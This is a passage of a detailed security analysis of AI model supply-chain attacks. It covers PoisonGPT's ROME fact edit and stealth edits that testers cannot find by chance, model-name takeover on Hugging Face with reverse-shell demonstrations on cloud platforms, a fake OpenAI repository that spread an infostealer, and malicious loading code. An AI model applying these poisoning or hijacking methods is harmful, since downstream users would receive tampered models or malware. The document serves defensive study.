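That conclusion holds for ToxiGen, but the result is little evidence about the model's other facts. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups, which doesn't require recalling Armstrong or related facts. Mithril also left out the two absolute scores. If GPT-J was mostly guessing on this benchmark, it would score about the same even after a much cruder edit.

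Gradient Defense replied that the edit was less surgical than Mithril claimed. Research on ROME mostly supports this, including the original paper by Meng and colleagues. They tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with randomly chosen unrelated facts, and accuracy was 24.2% both before and after the edit. They warned that this test was insensitive, because an edit is most likely to disturb neighbouring subjects. They also tested neighbours, meaning other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer. On GPT-J, the model Mithril used, the true answer was more likely than the planted one for 83.0% of neighbours before the edit and 78.9% after it.

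This was very precise by the standards of 2022. Ordinary fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, on the same facts left only 10.3% of neighbouring facts in GPT-J intact. "Surgical" is a fair description compared with that method, but the comparison does not justify the claim that other facts were unaffected.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a far worse figure in a more recent test, *EditRisk-Bench*. They planted false facts in several newer models and checked whether answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. They also ran general benchmarks, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and Natural Questions (short factual questions).

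| Source | Model | What the test checks | Before ROME | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin | GPT-J | Accuracy on ToxiGen | not published | within 0.1% |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | Neighbours keep the true answer ahead of the planted one | 83.0% | 78.9% |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | 100% by definition | 41.7% |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on BoolQ | 62.2% | 61.1% |
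| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Accuracy on Natural Questions | 33.0% | 31.9% |

On Llama 3, more than half of the unrelated answers changed, but both general benchmark scores moved by only about one point. A hub that compared benchmark scores would have seen almost no sign of the edit. Mithril was therefore right that standard benchmarks can miss an edit like this one, and its critics were right that a steady score does not mean an edit left unrelated answers unchanged.

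The gap between 78.9% and 41.7% comes partly from the different models and partly from how each group counted. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the neighbour test is too lenient. Suppose an edit moves one employee of the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model is then asked where a colleague works, and it passes if it still gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts, even if it now gives some third university the highest probability.

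Tests that require an exact match have the opposite fault, since they can count "MIT" as an error when the answer key has the full name. Some of the changes that Mao and colleagues counted may be harmless in this way. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's whole range of likely next words before and after the edit, which avoids both problems.

### How far the false fact spreads

ROME's edits usually still work when a prompt is reworded. Otherwise, they would be of little use for spreading misinformation. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J favoured the planted answer for 99.1% of rephrased prompts. In Mithril's example, the student's question about the first person to "set foot on the moon" was also worded differently from the edit.

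A ROME edit works in only one direction, so the edited model does not apply the false fact consistently. It may name Gagarin when a sentence starts with "the first man on the moon" and still describe Armstrong correctly when a sentence starts with his name. Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions takes two edits.

An edited model also usually fails to draw the conclusions that follow from a planted fact. When Mao and colleagues edited facts in Llama 3 with ROME, the model repeated the planted facts every time, but it reached the conclusion that followed from them on only 21.0% of multi-step questions, compared with 15.6% before the edit. A student who asked PoisonGPT which spacecraft carried the first man to the moon might well have received the right answer and noticed that it contradicted the planted fact.

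Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They found that ROME suppresses the old fact but leaves it in the model. They trained a single mask that switches off selected weights in the edited matrix, and it undid more than 70% of edits not used in training. Switching off a few weights could not restore the true fact if the edit had erased it.

### More precise edits since 2023

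The objection that ROME is imprecise applies less and less to editing in general. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, attribute the imprecision to ROME's linear correction, which means that each edit "pollutes the latent representation of every input". In the worked example, even a slight overlap with the target shifts a key a little, because the formula has no threshold below which a key stays unchanged. For most inputs, the shift is probably too small to change an answer.

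Their alternative adds the threshold by taking over one little-used unit in the feed-forward network. They rewrite its incoming weights so that it reacts only when the input almost exactly matches the vector produced by a chosen prompt. Its outgoing weights then push the model towards the desired answer. For any other prompt, the unit stays close to zero and barely affects the output.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that the probability of a random prompt activating the planted unit is at most 2 to the power −(1 + n)/2, where n measures how many independent directions the model's internal vectors spread over. If n were 20, the limit would be about 1 in 1,400. They tested 1,000 edits from each of two datasets on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Mamba, which has a different design from the other two. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the dataset activated the unit.

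A stealth edit is less useful for spreading misinformation because it works on only a single prompt. PoisonGPT had to give its false answer however a student worded the question, and an edit that covers many wordings necessarily affects more of the model. The stealth edit suits attackers who can type the prompt themselves, for example into a company's assistant that has access to a database. Sutton and colleagues suggest adding random typos to the prompt, or putting an unrelated sentence in front of it, so that a tester is unlikely to find it by chance.

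Other researchers have reduced the side effects of editing without limiting each edit to one prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely removed the side effects of ROME and its early successors. It also warns that more precise editing makes a harmful edit more likely to go undetected.

Precise edits can still leave detectable traces in a model's weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the planted answer from the edited matrix. It did so correctly for 97.6% of ROME edits to GPT-J, without any information about the question. They could also restore the original answer in up to 80% of cases by removing the strongest components of the edited matrix, which tend to contain ROME's change. On the newer Qwen2.5, the figure was only 63%. These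 methods require the investigator to know which matrix to examine. They also target edits to a few matrices, whereas an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model can change weights throughout the network.

PoisonGPT would have been much easier to catch, at least for somebody who suspected it, because the original GPT-J is public. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's would leave zeros everywhere except in the one matrix that ROME edited. Huynh and Hardouin argued that users cannot verify a model's origin because nobody can repeat its training exactly. That makes it hard to check whether the original publisher is honest, but checking a supposed copy requires only the original files.

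### Cost, reach and harm

The demonstration did show that such an edit takes little effort. Mithril specified the false fact in a few lines and ran published code. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), editing needs orders of magnitude fewer examples than conventional fine-tuning. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on the dangers of editing, lists ROME as needing one example per fact and changing at most 1% of a model's weights. It also cites a test in which MEMIT, ROME's successor, changed ten facts in a model slightly larger than GPT-J in under three minutes.

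Uploading the edited model was just as easy. Mithril had no trouble registering an account whose name was one letter away from a well-known laboratory's. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody verifies what publishers claim about their modified models.

The demonstration was badly suited to testing whether anyone would fall for the lookalike name. The page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, though it did not mention the false fact. Vice reports more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Some of these were probably Mithril's own, since the benchmark commands in its article load the model from the lookalike address, and readers who repeated the test would have added more.

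Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew about the edit, and that it was very unlikely anyone had left out the "h" by accident. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible given how few downloads there were. Real attackers have since used lookalike names, as with the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026.

Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its account, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged, so everyone who requested GPT-J from the correct address received the original model. To reach those users, Mithril would have had to use a stolen password or take over EleutherAI's namespace, and it did not try to do either.

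The article's larger warnings go well beyond the experiment. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a state pushing a poisoned model to the top of a public ranking and spreading misinformation around the world, "shaking entire democracies". Many people would have to choose that model and keep using it, whereas PoisonGPT was a copy of an ageing model that Huynh described as "not very powerful". PoisonGPT clearly meets one element of the stress scenario, because the tampering changed the model's answers to users. It partly meets another, because the edit passed the only benchmark that Mithril tried.

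Attackers do not seem to have adopted the method over the next year and a half. In February 2025, Youssef and colleagues listed five works on malicious uses of model editing, including planting falsehoods, bias and backdoors and removing safety training, and all five were research papers.

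## Re-registering abandoned account names to replace models

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could take over a model's address on Hugging Face without a break-in. If the publisher's account had been deleted, anyone could register its name and upload a model under the old model's name. The replacement could reach everyone whose software already loaded the model from that address, whereas Mithril's lookalike account could only catch people who overlooked a missing letter.

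Hugging Face does not allow two accounts to share a name at the same time. But when an owner deletes an account, its name becomes available again, and libraries that load models do not check who holds it.

Account names were sometimes freed for innocent reasons. In the forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, a staff member deleted the accounts of users who had asked for help after picking the wrong name, so that they could "start over". One of them lost access to a Persian language model when its organisation disappeared too, and had to upload the model again.

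### When the author deletes the account

The simpler route begins when an author deletes an account, which also removes its models. Programs that request one of these models then get a 404 ("not found") error. An attacker registers the free account name, creates a repository with the old model's name and uploads different files. Programs that still request the original model now download the attacker's files, with no change to their code.

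A developer whose program breaks because the model is missing will probably look it up, find that the author has gone, and choose another model. But an old program may have no maintainer, and a server that loaded the model before the deletion can keep running without an error. If that server restarts after the takeover, it loads the attacker's files.

### When the model moves to a new owner

The other route starts when a model's owner transfers it to a different account, for example after one company buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one with HTTP code 307. The loading library follows the redirect automatically, so programs written before the transfer keep working.

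The redirect continues even if the old owner deletes their account, but the account name becomes available. If an attacker registers that name and creates a model with the same name as the original, the new repository takes priority over the redirect. Programs that still use the old address then receive the attacker's files.

Users get no warning because the address never stops working. It leads first to the original model, then to the same model at its new location, and finally to the attacker's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* also cites this lack of downtime as a reason the transfer route may draw less suspicion.

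Redirects used to be less reliable. A contributor to the forum thread *How to change your username* describes a 2022 case in which an old address worked in a browser but failed when Transformers tried to load the model. Developers fixed a related fault that August. Better redirects keep programs running, but users no longer see an error that might have led them to update the address.

A person who opened the model's page might notice the change, because an attacker's replacement starts with no likes or downloads. When a model moves to another account, Hugging Face moves those counts with it. Unit 42's test model had no likes. A program that fetches the model by its address does not check these counts.

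### An earlier warning in 2023

The security company Legit Security had already published a version of the transfer route in 2023, under the name AIJacking. *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* starts with renamed accounts, whose old names became available without any deletion. The company renamed its own test account, saw that Hugging Face redirected requests, and found that a new account could claim the old name.

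The researchers then looked for real accounts with the same weakness. Hugging Face has no public archive of past names, so they used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites. They collected model names from several dates, requested each model and kept those that redirected to a renamed account. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive was incomplete.

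The main example was sberbank-ai, the former name of the account ai-forever. Legit Security was able to register the old name, even though the account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, in The Information, cites the company's co-founder Liav Caspi for the claim that the weakness could have corrupted "hundreds of thousands of developer apps". That figure is suspiciously close to the download count, which would overstate the number of apps because one app can produce many downloads.

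### The tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Unit 42 also tested whether large cloud companies would run a replaced model. Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running AI systems. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers choose a Hugging Face model and start it on Google's computers in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model means that Google has verified that it can run there. Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face Models* describes this verification in terms of "deployment settings", though the mark is easy to mistake for a safety check.

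Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the accounts that had published the models in Google's catalogue still existed on Hugging Face. Several did not, yet their models still carried the check mark. The researchers registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model with the expected name and a payload that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained control of the environment it ran in.

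That environment was a dedicated, isolated container with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. The researchers do not report escaping it. An attacker there could presumably still read what the customer sent to the model and change the model's answers.

The researchers repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent platform. Its catalogue also listed several models whose authors' account names were free to register. The researchers registered one of these names, uploaded another model with a reverse shell and ran it through Azure. This gave them the same permissions as the endpoint, the service that passes requests to the model. They call this an initial access point into the user's Azure environment but do not report moving on to other systems.

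Both tests were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the payloads afterwards. Neither test shows a break-in at Google or Microsoft itself, or access to another customer's data. The researchers do not say how long the two models were online or whether anyone else ran them in that time.

### How many models and projects were exposed

Saraf and Balassiano found "several" replaceable models in each of the two cloud catalogues, and several more on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists that offers thousands of models from Hugging Face. They give no exact counts and do not describe a test on Kaggle.

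In open-source software, they counted "thousands" of projects, including some well-known ones. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that fetch models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names, and checked whether each model author's account no longer existed and its name was available. They did not publish a list of the projects or say how many they had searched.

The count includes both projects whose model has vanished and projects whose model has moved. The second group is at greater risk because its projects still work, whereas those in the first should already be failing, which would have alerted their developers. The researchers also found replaceable names in example notebooks and documentation, where they do harm only if somebody runs or copies the example. But a search of GitHub misses companies' private code, so the number of affected projects could be higher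 or lower than the count. Nobody has estimated how many people use them.

### What Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from running them on Vertex AI. This closes the gap the researchers used, as long as the check runs before someone else registers the name. After that, the author exists again, so a search for missing authors would not flag the model. Google may also compare the new account with the old one, but Unit 42 mentions no such comparison.

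Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports a specific change at Google but none at Microsoft or Hugging Face.

In May 2025, before Unit 42 published, Microsoft (2025) said it would host the weights of certain Hugging Face models on Azure. When Azure loads a model from Microsoft's own copy, the model no longer depends on who controls its address on the hub. According to Hugging Face, the shared catalogue admits only models that pass its security tests, store their weights in safetensors and need no custom code. Hugging Face later described similar rules that allow some custom code.

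These rules should exclude most models that carry a reverse shell, if Microsoft reapplies them whenever a model changes. They do not address the takeover itself, so an attacker could still publish altered weights in a valid safetensors file. It is unclear whether Unit 42 ran its Azure test before or after the rules took effect.

Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information, the mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets, while staff retired the less popular ones by hand. The mechanism had not retired sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face blocklisted that name only after the report. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that deleted names were still open to anyone and that the risk remained.

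Hugging Face may well block more names than it did in 2023, but it does not publicly document how it treats freed names today. Its *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a repository, but does not cover the names of deleted accounts. In July 2026 the contributor to *How to change your username* searched the public documentation and could not find out whether the hub reserves an organisation's old name after a change, or how long a redirect lasts. Another user had asked about redirects in June and received no official answer.

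Other software registries have faced the same problem. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the security company Sonatype calls the weakness "repo-jacking by another name". He notes that some registries use "security-holding" packages, which occupy a name so that an attacker cannot take it. A model hub could do the same for every deleted account that once had public models, but this would also block new users who want those names for legitimate reasons.

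### What a pinned project receives after a takeover

In an invented example, a company called Oldlab publishes a model at Oldlab/translator. Two projects use it. Project A requests the model by its address alone, while Project B also specifies an exact version, whose fingerprint begins with 3f9c. Another company, Newlab, then buys Oldlab, moves the model to Newlab/translator and deletes the Oldlab account.

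| Stage | What the hub does with Oldlab/translator | Project A (address only) | Project B (pinned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Sends Oldlab's files | Latest version from Oldlab | Version 3f9c |
| After the transfer | Redirects to Newlab/translator | Latest version from Newlab | Version 3f9c |
| After Newlab deletes the Oldlab account | Still redirects | Latest version from Newlab | Version 3f9c |
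| After an attacker takes the name Oldlab | Sends the attacker's files | The attacker's files | An error message |

Project B gets an error because the attacker's repository has no version 3f9c. Repositories on Hugging Face use Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Git calculates each version's fingerprint from its contents and history, so different files produce a different fingerprint. An attacker who had a complete copy of Oldlab's repository could re-upload the old version, but Project B would receive the original, harmless files.

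If Oldlab had closed without selling the model, both projects would have failed as soon as it deleted the account. After the takeover, Project A would have started working again, and its developers might have assumed that a temporary fault had ended. Project B would have continued to fail.

If an account name changes hands, pinning a model to a trusted version makes the download fail, as Legit Security says, because that version is no longer at the address. SC Media overstates the protection when it describes pinning as a way to fetch the trusted version anyway. A computer that already has the pinned version in its cache can keep using it, but a computer without it has to get the files from somewhere else.

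The pin also has to be a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the repository. The same setting accepts a label, such as "main" for the current version, but an attacker's repository can have a label with the same name.

Whether a payload in the attacker's files would run in Project A depends on the project's PyTorch version and whether it has enabled trust_remote_code. Saraf and Balassiano do not say which kind of file carried their payload, so their tests do not show how many ordinary projects would have run it.

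### The costs of pinning and private copies

A pinned project stops receiving updates, including corrections and security improvements such as a publisher's switch from pickle to safetensors. Someone has to watch for new versions, test them and change the fingerprint by hand. If the original disappears, the failed download can also keep a service from restarting.

A company that pins every model in its own code can still run someone else's library that fetches another model by name. Unit 42 found replaceable names in the default settings of popular projects, where a user may never see them. Unit 42 therefore recommends searching all code for model addresses, including comments and default values.

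Hugging Face has long let users pin a model, which means downloading a fixed version by its fingerprint. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) lists this among the hub's protections, alongside measures such as verified organisations, and concludes that the hub's defences were incomplete or not widely adopted. Pinning one model takes little work, but the default is still to fetch the latest version.

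For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends keeping a private copy of the model in a trusted place, so that the system keeps working whatever happens to the model's address on the hub. The organisation then has to pay for storage, replace old copies itself, and check each model before copying it, using scanners that miss many attacks.

Developers may not have to rewrite their programs for this. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to change the settings of Hugging Face's software so that it sends requests to a company's own store. The instructions also raise the download time limit to 86,400 seconds (one day), presumably because model files can be very large.

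Such a store helps only if the company controls what enters it. If the store fetches missing models from the hub on request, the first request after a takeover could bring in the attacker's version, which would then be passed on to everyone else in the company. Pinning the version before copying it avoids this.

### No known attack by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public report documents an attacker using a re-registered Hugging Face name against real users. The known takeovers are demonstrations by Legit Security and Unit 42.

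A summary by the security company Aviatrix is more likely a garbled account of the research than evidence of a separate attack. It dates the technique to early 2024 and describes "threat actors" who uploaded malicious models and compromised systems. However, it identifies no attacker or victim, and its date matches neither Legit Security's publication in 2023 nor Unit 42's in 2025.

An attack could have gone unnoticed, especially through the transfer route. Without a public record of who has owned each name, outsiders cannot easily tell a returning publisher from a stranger. Registering a new account is also easier for attackers, since they don't have to search for a valuable abandoned name. The attacker behind a set of malicious models in November 2026 used a new account, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

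In the closest related case, another demonstration from the same month, the abandoned name was a web domain. Antipov (2026), in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro*, reports that Alon Hertz and colleagues took over the account behind Kokoro-82M, a text-to-speech model with more than 180 million downloads. After the developer let the domain hexgrad.com lapse, Hertz's team registered it and used Hugging Face's ordinary password recovery to enter the account, which still existed.

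This gave the team control of the original repository, with its download count and reputation intact. Projects that fetched the latest version would have received whatever the team uploaded, while projects pinned to the old version would have kept receiving it for as long as it remained there. The team tested altered weights only on its own computer, and there is no evidence that anyone has distributed a tampered version of Kokoro.

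## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository of May 2026

In May 2026, somebody got a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter to the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with a copied description and popularity figures that were almost certainly fake. They used their own account, whereas Hertz's team had to enter a real developer's account to reach Kokoro's users. The main report on the case is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI.

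### The real model and the copy

OpenAI released Privacy Filter on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model finds names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and other private details in a text and replaces them with labels. OpenAI presents its main advantage as being small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the unfiltered text never has to leave the user's machine. Running it locally requires downloading it, and the people who do are likely to handle sensitive data.

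The genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter, and the copy was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, the use of a name that people reach by mistyping another, but "Open-OSS" is an unlikely typo for "openai". PoisonGPT's account name, by contrast, was only one letter different from the name it imitated. "Open-OSS" sounded plausible and may have been meant to recall gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier family of open models. The fake page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's PDF about the model.

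The fake page differed from the original in one place. It told users to copy the whole repository to their computer and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS, whereas OpenAI's *privacy-filter* page explains how to use the model with standard libraries. Small research projects often ask people to run a set-up script, so the request may not have looked odd.

### From the script to the stolen passwords

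HiddenLayer divides the attack into six stages, starting with the page itself. On a Windows computer, the rest went roughly like this:

1. The script printed output from a pretend training run, so that it looked like a program preparing a model.
2. It fetched a command from a public website where anyone can post text, and ran it in a hidden window.
3. The command downloaded a second script. This one asked for administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain files, and downloaded the final program.
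4. The final program, an infostealer, collected saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and keys for remote servers. It also took screenshots, and then sent everything to the attacker.

On Linux and macOS, the second step failed without an error message. The infostealer ran once without installing itself permanently, and the set-up script deleted the scheduled task that had started it. Stolen login cookies can let a thief into an account without the password or the second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

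The user started the malicious program by hand, so the attack required neither tampered weights nor a flaw in the hub. HiddenLayer reports no tampering with the weights, and the hub stored the files and displayed the description as it does for every other repository. PyTorch's restricted loader and the trust_remote_code setting could not have stopped the program, because both apply only when a library loads a model. Preferring safetensors would have made no difference either.

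Pinning would also have been of limited use, because the attacker could change the command that the pinned script fetched without touching the repository. The infostealer itself was not stored on the hub, so a scanner that checked every file there would have found only the script that led to it. HiddenLayer does not report whether Hugging Face's scanners had flagged that script.

### First place in under 18 hours

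HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May, when it was already among the top trending models. The repository reached first place on the trending list before Hugging Face disabled it, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer reported it to Hugging Face's security team and confirmed the removal by the early morning of 8 May, California time.

HiddenLayer may not have been the first to notice the malware. According to TokenFeed's *A privacy filter on Hugging Face was stealing data instead*, a user of the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA identified it and reported it to Hugging Face and Microsoft. TokenFeed is a weak source, and it is unclear whether the user or HiddenLayer reported the malware first. The published accounts credit outsiders with the discovery.

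HiddenLayer's first short alert, written while the repository was still online, called the download figure "likely artificially inflated". Its full report said that both downloads and likes were "almost certainly" inflated. The published evidence concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits. Another 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 followed neither pattern. Real people do choose names like these, but it is hard to imagine 98.5% of an ordinary group of users doing so.

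HiddenLayer gives no comparable breakdown of the downloads, but the figure is implausible for other reasons. It averages almost four downloads a second for 18 hours. If each came from a different person, nearly one in fifty of Hugging Face's 13 million users would have downloaded the same model in less than a day. Company servers are unlikely to explain the total, because few would already have been using a day-old repository from an unknown account. A simple script could have produced most of the downloads.

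This evidence doesn't show how many downloads were real. The number could be a few dozen or many thousands, and only Hugging Face has the server records that might separate real downloads from fake ones.

### How downloads became infected computers

Some news reports treated the download figure as a count of victims. In TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić wrote that criminals had distributed the infostealer "to more than 240,000 computers". CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reported that an estimated 244,000 users had executed the script, though HiddenLayer never made such an estimate.

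Other outlets reported the same material more carefully. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* included HiddenLayer's warning alongside the figures. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* explained that the attackers had probably made some of the downloads themselves to push the repository up the ranking.

A genuine download led to an infection only if the person ran the script on Windows and, normally, clicked "yes" on the prompt for administrator rights. Any antivirus program also had to miss the malware. The infostealer checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security researchers use to study malware.

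### What is known about victims

No confirmed victims are known. HiddenLayer saw the infostealer send data to the attacker's server, but only in its own test environment. It advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and replace every password and key stored on it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many people were affected.

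The repository probably had some victims, since it spent some hours in front of a large audience with a famous company's description and a working infostealer. They may not have traced the theft back to it. The security company KELA, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, attributed at least 347 million stolen credentials to infostealers on about 3.9 million machines, or roughly 90 per machine. At that rate, 100 infected computers would have yielded about 9,000 passwords and other credentials, so the harm could be considerable even if the number of victims was a tiny fraction of 244,000.

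The harm would be of the same kind that other malware causes. Nobody received a false answer from a tampered model, and no organisation is known to have used the repository in its daily work. The evidence that the repository was widely used is its huge download count, which was probably fake.

### Six more repositories and an npm package

Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed an account named anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that account, all uploaded on 24 April, with a script nearly identical to the fake filter's that fetched its command from the same web address. One person or group very likely ran both anthfu and the account that hosted the fake filter, or at least supplied them.

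The six names were borrowed from those of other well-known models. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and most of the others were long technical names ending in "GGUF" that suggested compressed or combined versions of models such as Qwen. Home users are used to getting such versions from unfamiliar accounts, so these didn't need a lookalike account name.

HiddenLayer gives no download figures for the six linked repositories. Fadilpašić reports that Hugging Face took them down too. If they were still online when HiddenLayer traced them, they had lasted about two weeks, far longer than the repository that reached first place, whose faked popularity probably attracted investigators as well as victims.

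The connection to a second campaign is much looser. Rizzo, of the security company Panther, had described a malicious package named trevlo on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, in *Sober Up! npm Typosquat Delivers Winos4.0 Implant via Multi-Stage PowerShell Dropper* (Rizzo, 2026). The package posed as Express, a popular tool for building websites, and installed a remote-control program called Winos 4.0 on Windows computers. It had 866 downloads in a month. The two campaigns overlapped in time and at one point shared a server:

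| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 April | The npm campaign begins |
| 21 April | Somebody registers the domain of the npm campaign's newest control server |
| 22 April | OpenAI releases Privacy Filter |
| 24 April | The account anthfu uploads its six repositories |
| 26 April | The server that distributes the infostealer also offers another program, which contacts the npm campaign's control server |
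| 7 May | HiddenLayer finds Open-OSS/privacy-filter |
| By 8 May | Hugging Face removes it |

HiddenLayer concludes from the shared server that the campaigns are "possibly linked" and likely part of a broader operation against open-source software, but it names no group. The Hacker News (2026) repeats this cautious wording but adds that investigators attribute ValleyRAT, another name for Winos 4.0, exclusively to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. A reader could easily conclude from this that Silver Fox was behind the fake OpenAI model.

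Rizzo's report does not support that step, and the attacker is still unknown. Earlier Winos campaigns have been tied to actors linked to China, but the program is publicly available, and Rizzo warns that the tool alone cannot show who used it. People who ran the fake Privacy Filter received a different program. Two unrelated criminals might have rented the same server or bought services from the same supplier.

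### What a trending place is worth

*Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) argued that malicious models matter only if something leads people to run them. 5stars217, a security researcher, had used such models in authorised tests of companies' defences and named confusion over organisation names as the main thing that made the attack feasible. Mithril's lookalike name, however, had drawn only about 40 downloads. The attacker in May 2026 added a way to show the page to people who were not looking for it.

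A trending list suits an attacker better than a list of the most downloaded models of all time, because a burst of activity is enough to lead it, while leading the all-time list would take hundreds of millions of downloads. A sudden rise is also less suspicious on a trending list, since new models naturally have short histories. The timing also helped the attacker, because OpenAI's release was two weeks old and people were still discovering the real model.

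Outsiders cannot tell exactly what moved the repository up Hugging Face's trending list. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether the list depends on downloads, likes or updates, and another replied that the formula was "probably not publicized". Keeping the formula secret makes the ranking somewhat harder to manipulate, but it didn't prevent this attack, and it leaves users unable to judge what a high rank means.

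Downloads and likes don't show that anyone inspected the files. The account name would have been a better guide in this case, because OpenAI publishes under "openai". Hugging Face also verifies some organisations, and says that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts. A missing verification mark is weaker evidence of a fake than the wrong account name, because many honest publishers don't have one either.

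The same method soon appeared on a larger scale. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting small web apps, connected to 1,559 GitHub repositories. The campaign, which involved no AI models, advertised cheats for games such as Roblox and led users to password-stealing malware. Some of the GitHub accounts had exchanged roughly 340,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes.

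### Hugging Face's rules since the case

The attack broke Hugging Face's existing content policy, which bans malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* quotes the policy as also banning "incentivizing manipulation" of the hub's metrics, for example by exchanging rewards for likes. That clause fits this case imperfectly, because an attacker doesn't have to reward accounts they control, but the policy also bans spam. After a report, Hugging Face can remove a repository from its rankings, disable it or suspend the account.

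The policy is dated 10 April 2025. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows no change to it between 11 May and 21 October 2026.

Hugging Face has announced many new features since May, but apparently none that changes the trending list, how it verifies accounts or how it treats impersonators. The late May and June entries in its *Changelog* (2026) include a way to hide modified versions of other models and a safer method for publishing from automated systems. Hugging Face could have adjusted the trending formula without announcing it, as the formula was never public.

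By November, Hugging Face had added passkeys, which let people log in with a fingerprint or security key. Passkeys protect accounts from theft but do not stop anyone from creating an imitation. Hugging Face had also added a filter that shows only one author's models. Filtering for "openai" would have hidden the fake in May, but people browsing the trending list usually have not chosen an author yet.

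## Fake models that carry malicious loading code, autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, two attackers published fake models with a payload hidden in the Python code that a loading library runs while it prepares a model. Loading the model with trust_remote_code switched on was enough to run the payload, whereas the fake Privacy Filter only harmed people who followed the instructions on its page and started a script themselves. One of the two campaigns earned its operator money, and it is the first case here with good evidence that a payload ran on other people's machines.

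### From the settings file to the author's code

Most settings files describe a network that the Transformers library can already build. For a new design, the author can add an entry called auto_map, which lists the Python files in the repository that contain the missing code. If trust_remote_code is off, the library does not run these files. It uses its own code if it supports the design, and otherwise stops unless the user gives permission. If the setting is on, the library imports the files before it opens the weights. Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom, including any code an attacker has added.

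A fake model therefore does not need any weights. It may fail to load when the library looks for them, but by then the harmful program is already running.

An auto_map entry can expose a fake that borrows the name of a famous model. Transformers has included code for the Llama and Qwen2 families for years, so an ordinary copy of either doesn't need one. A user who opens the settings file can see the entry, but a server that loads models automatically with trust_remote_code on will load the fake without checking for it.

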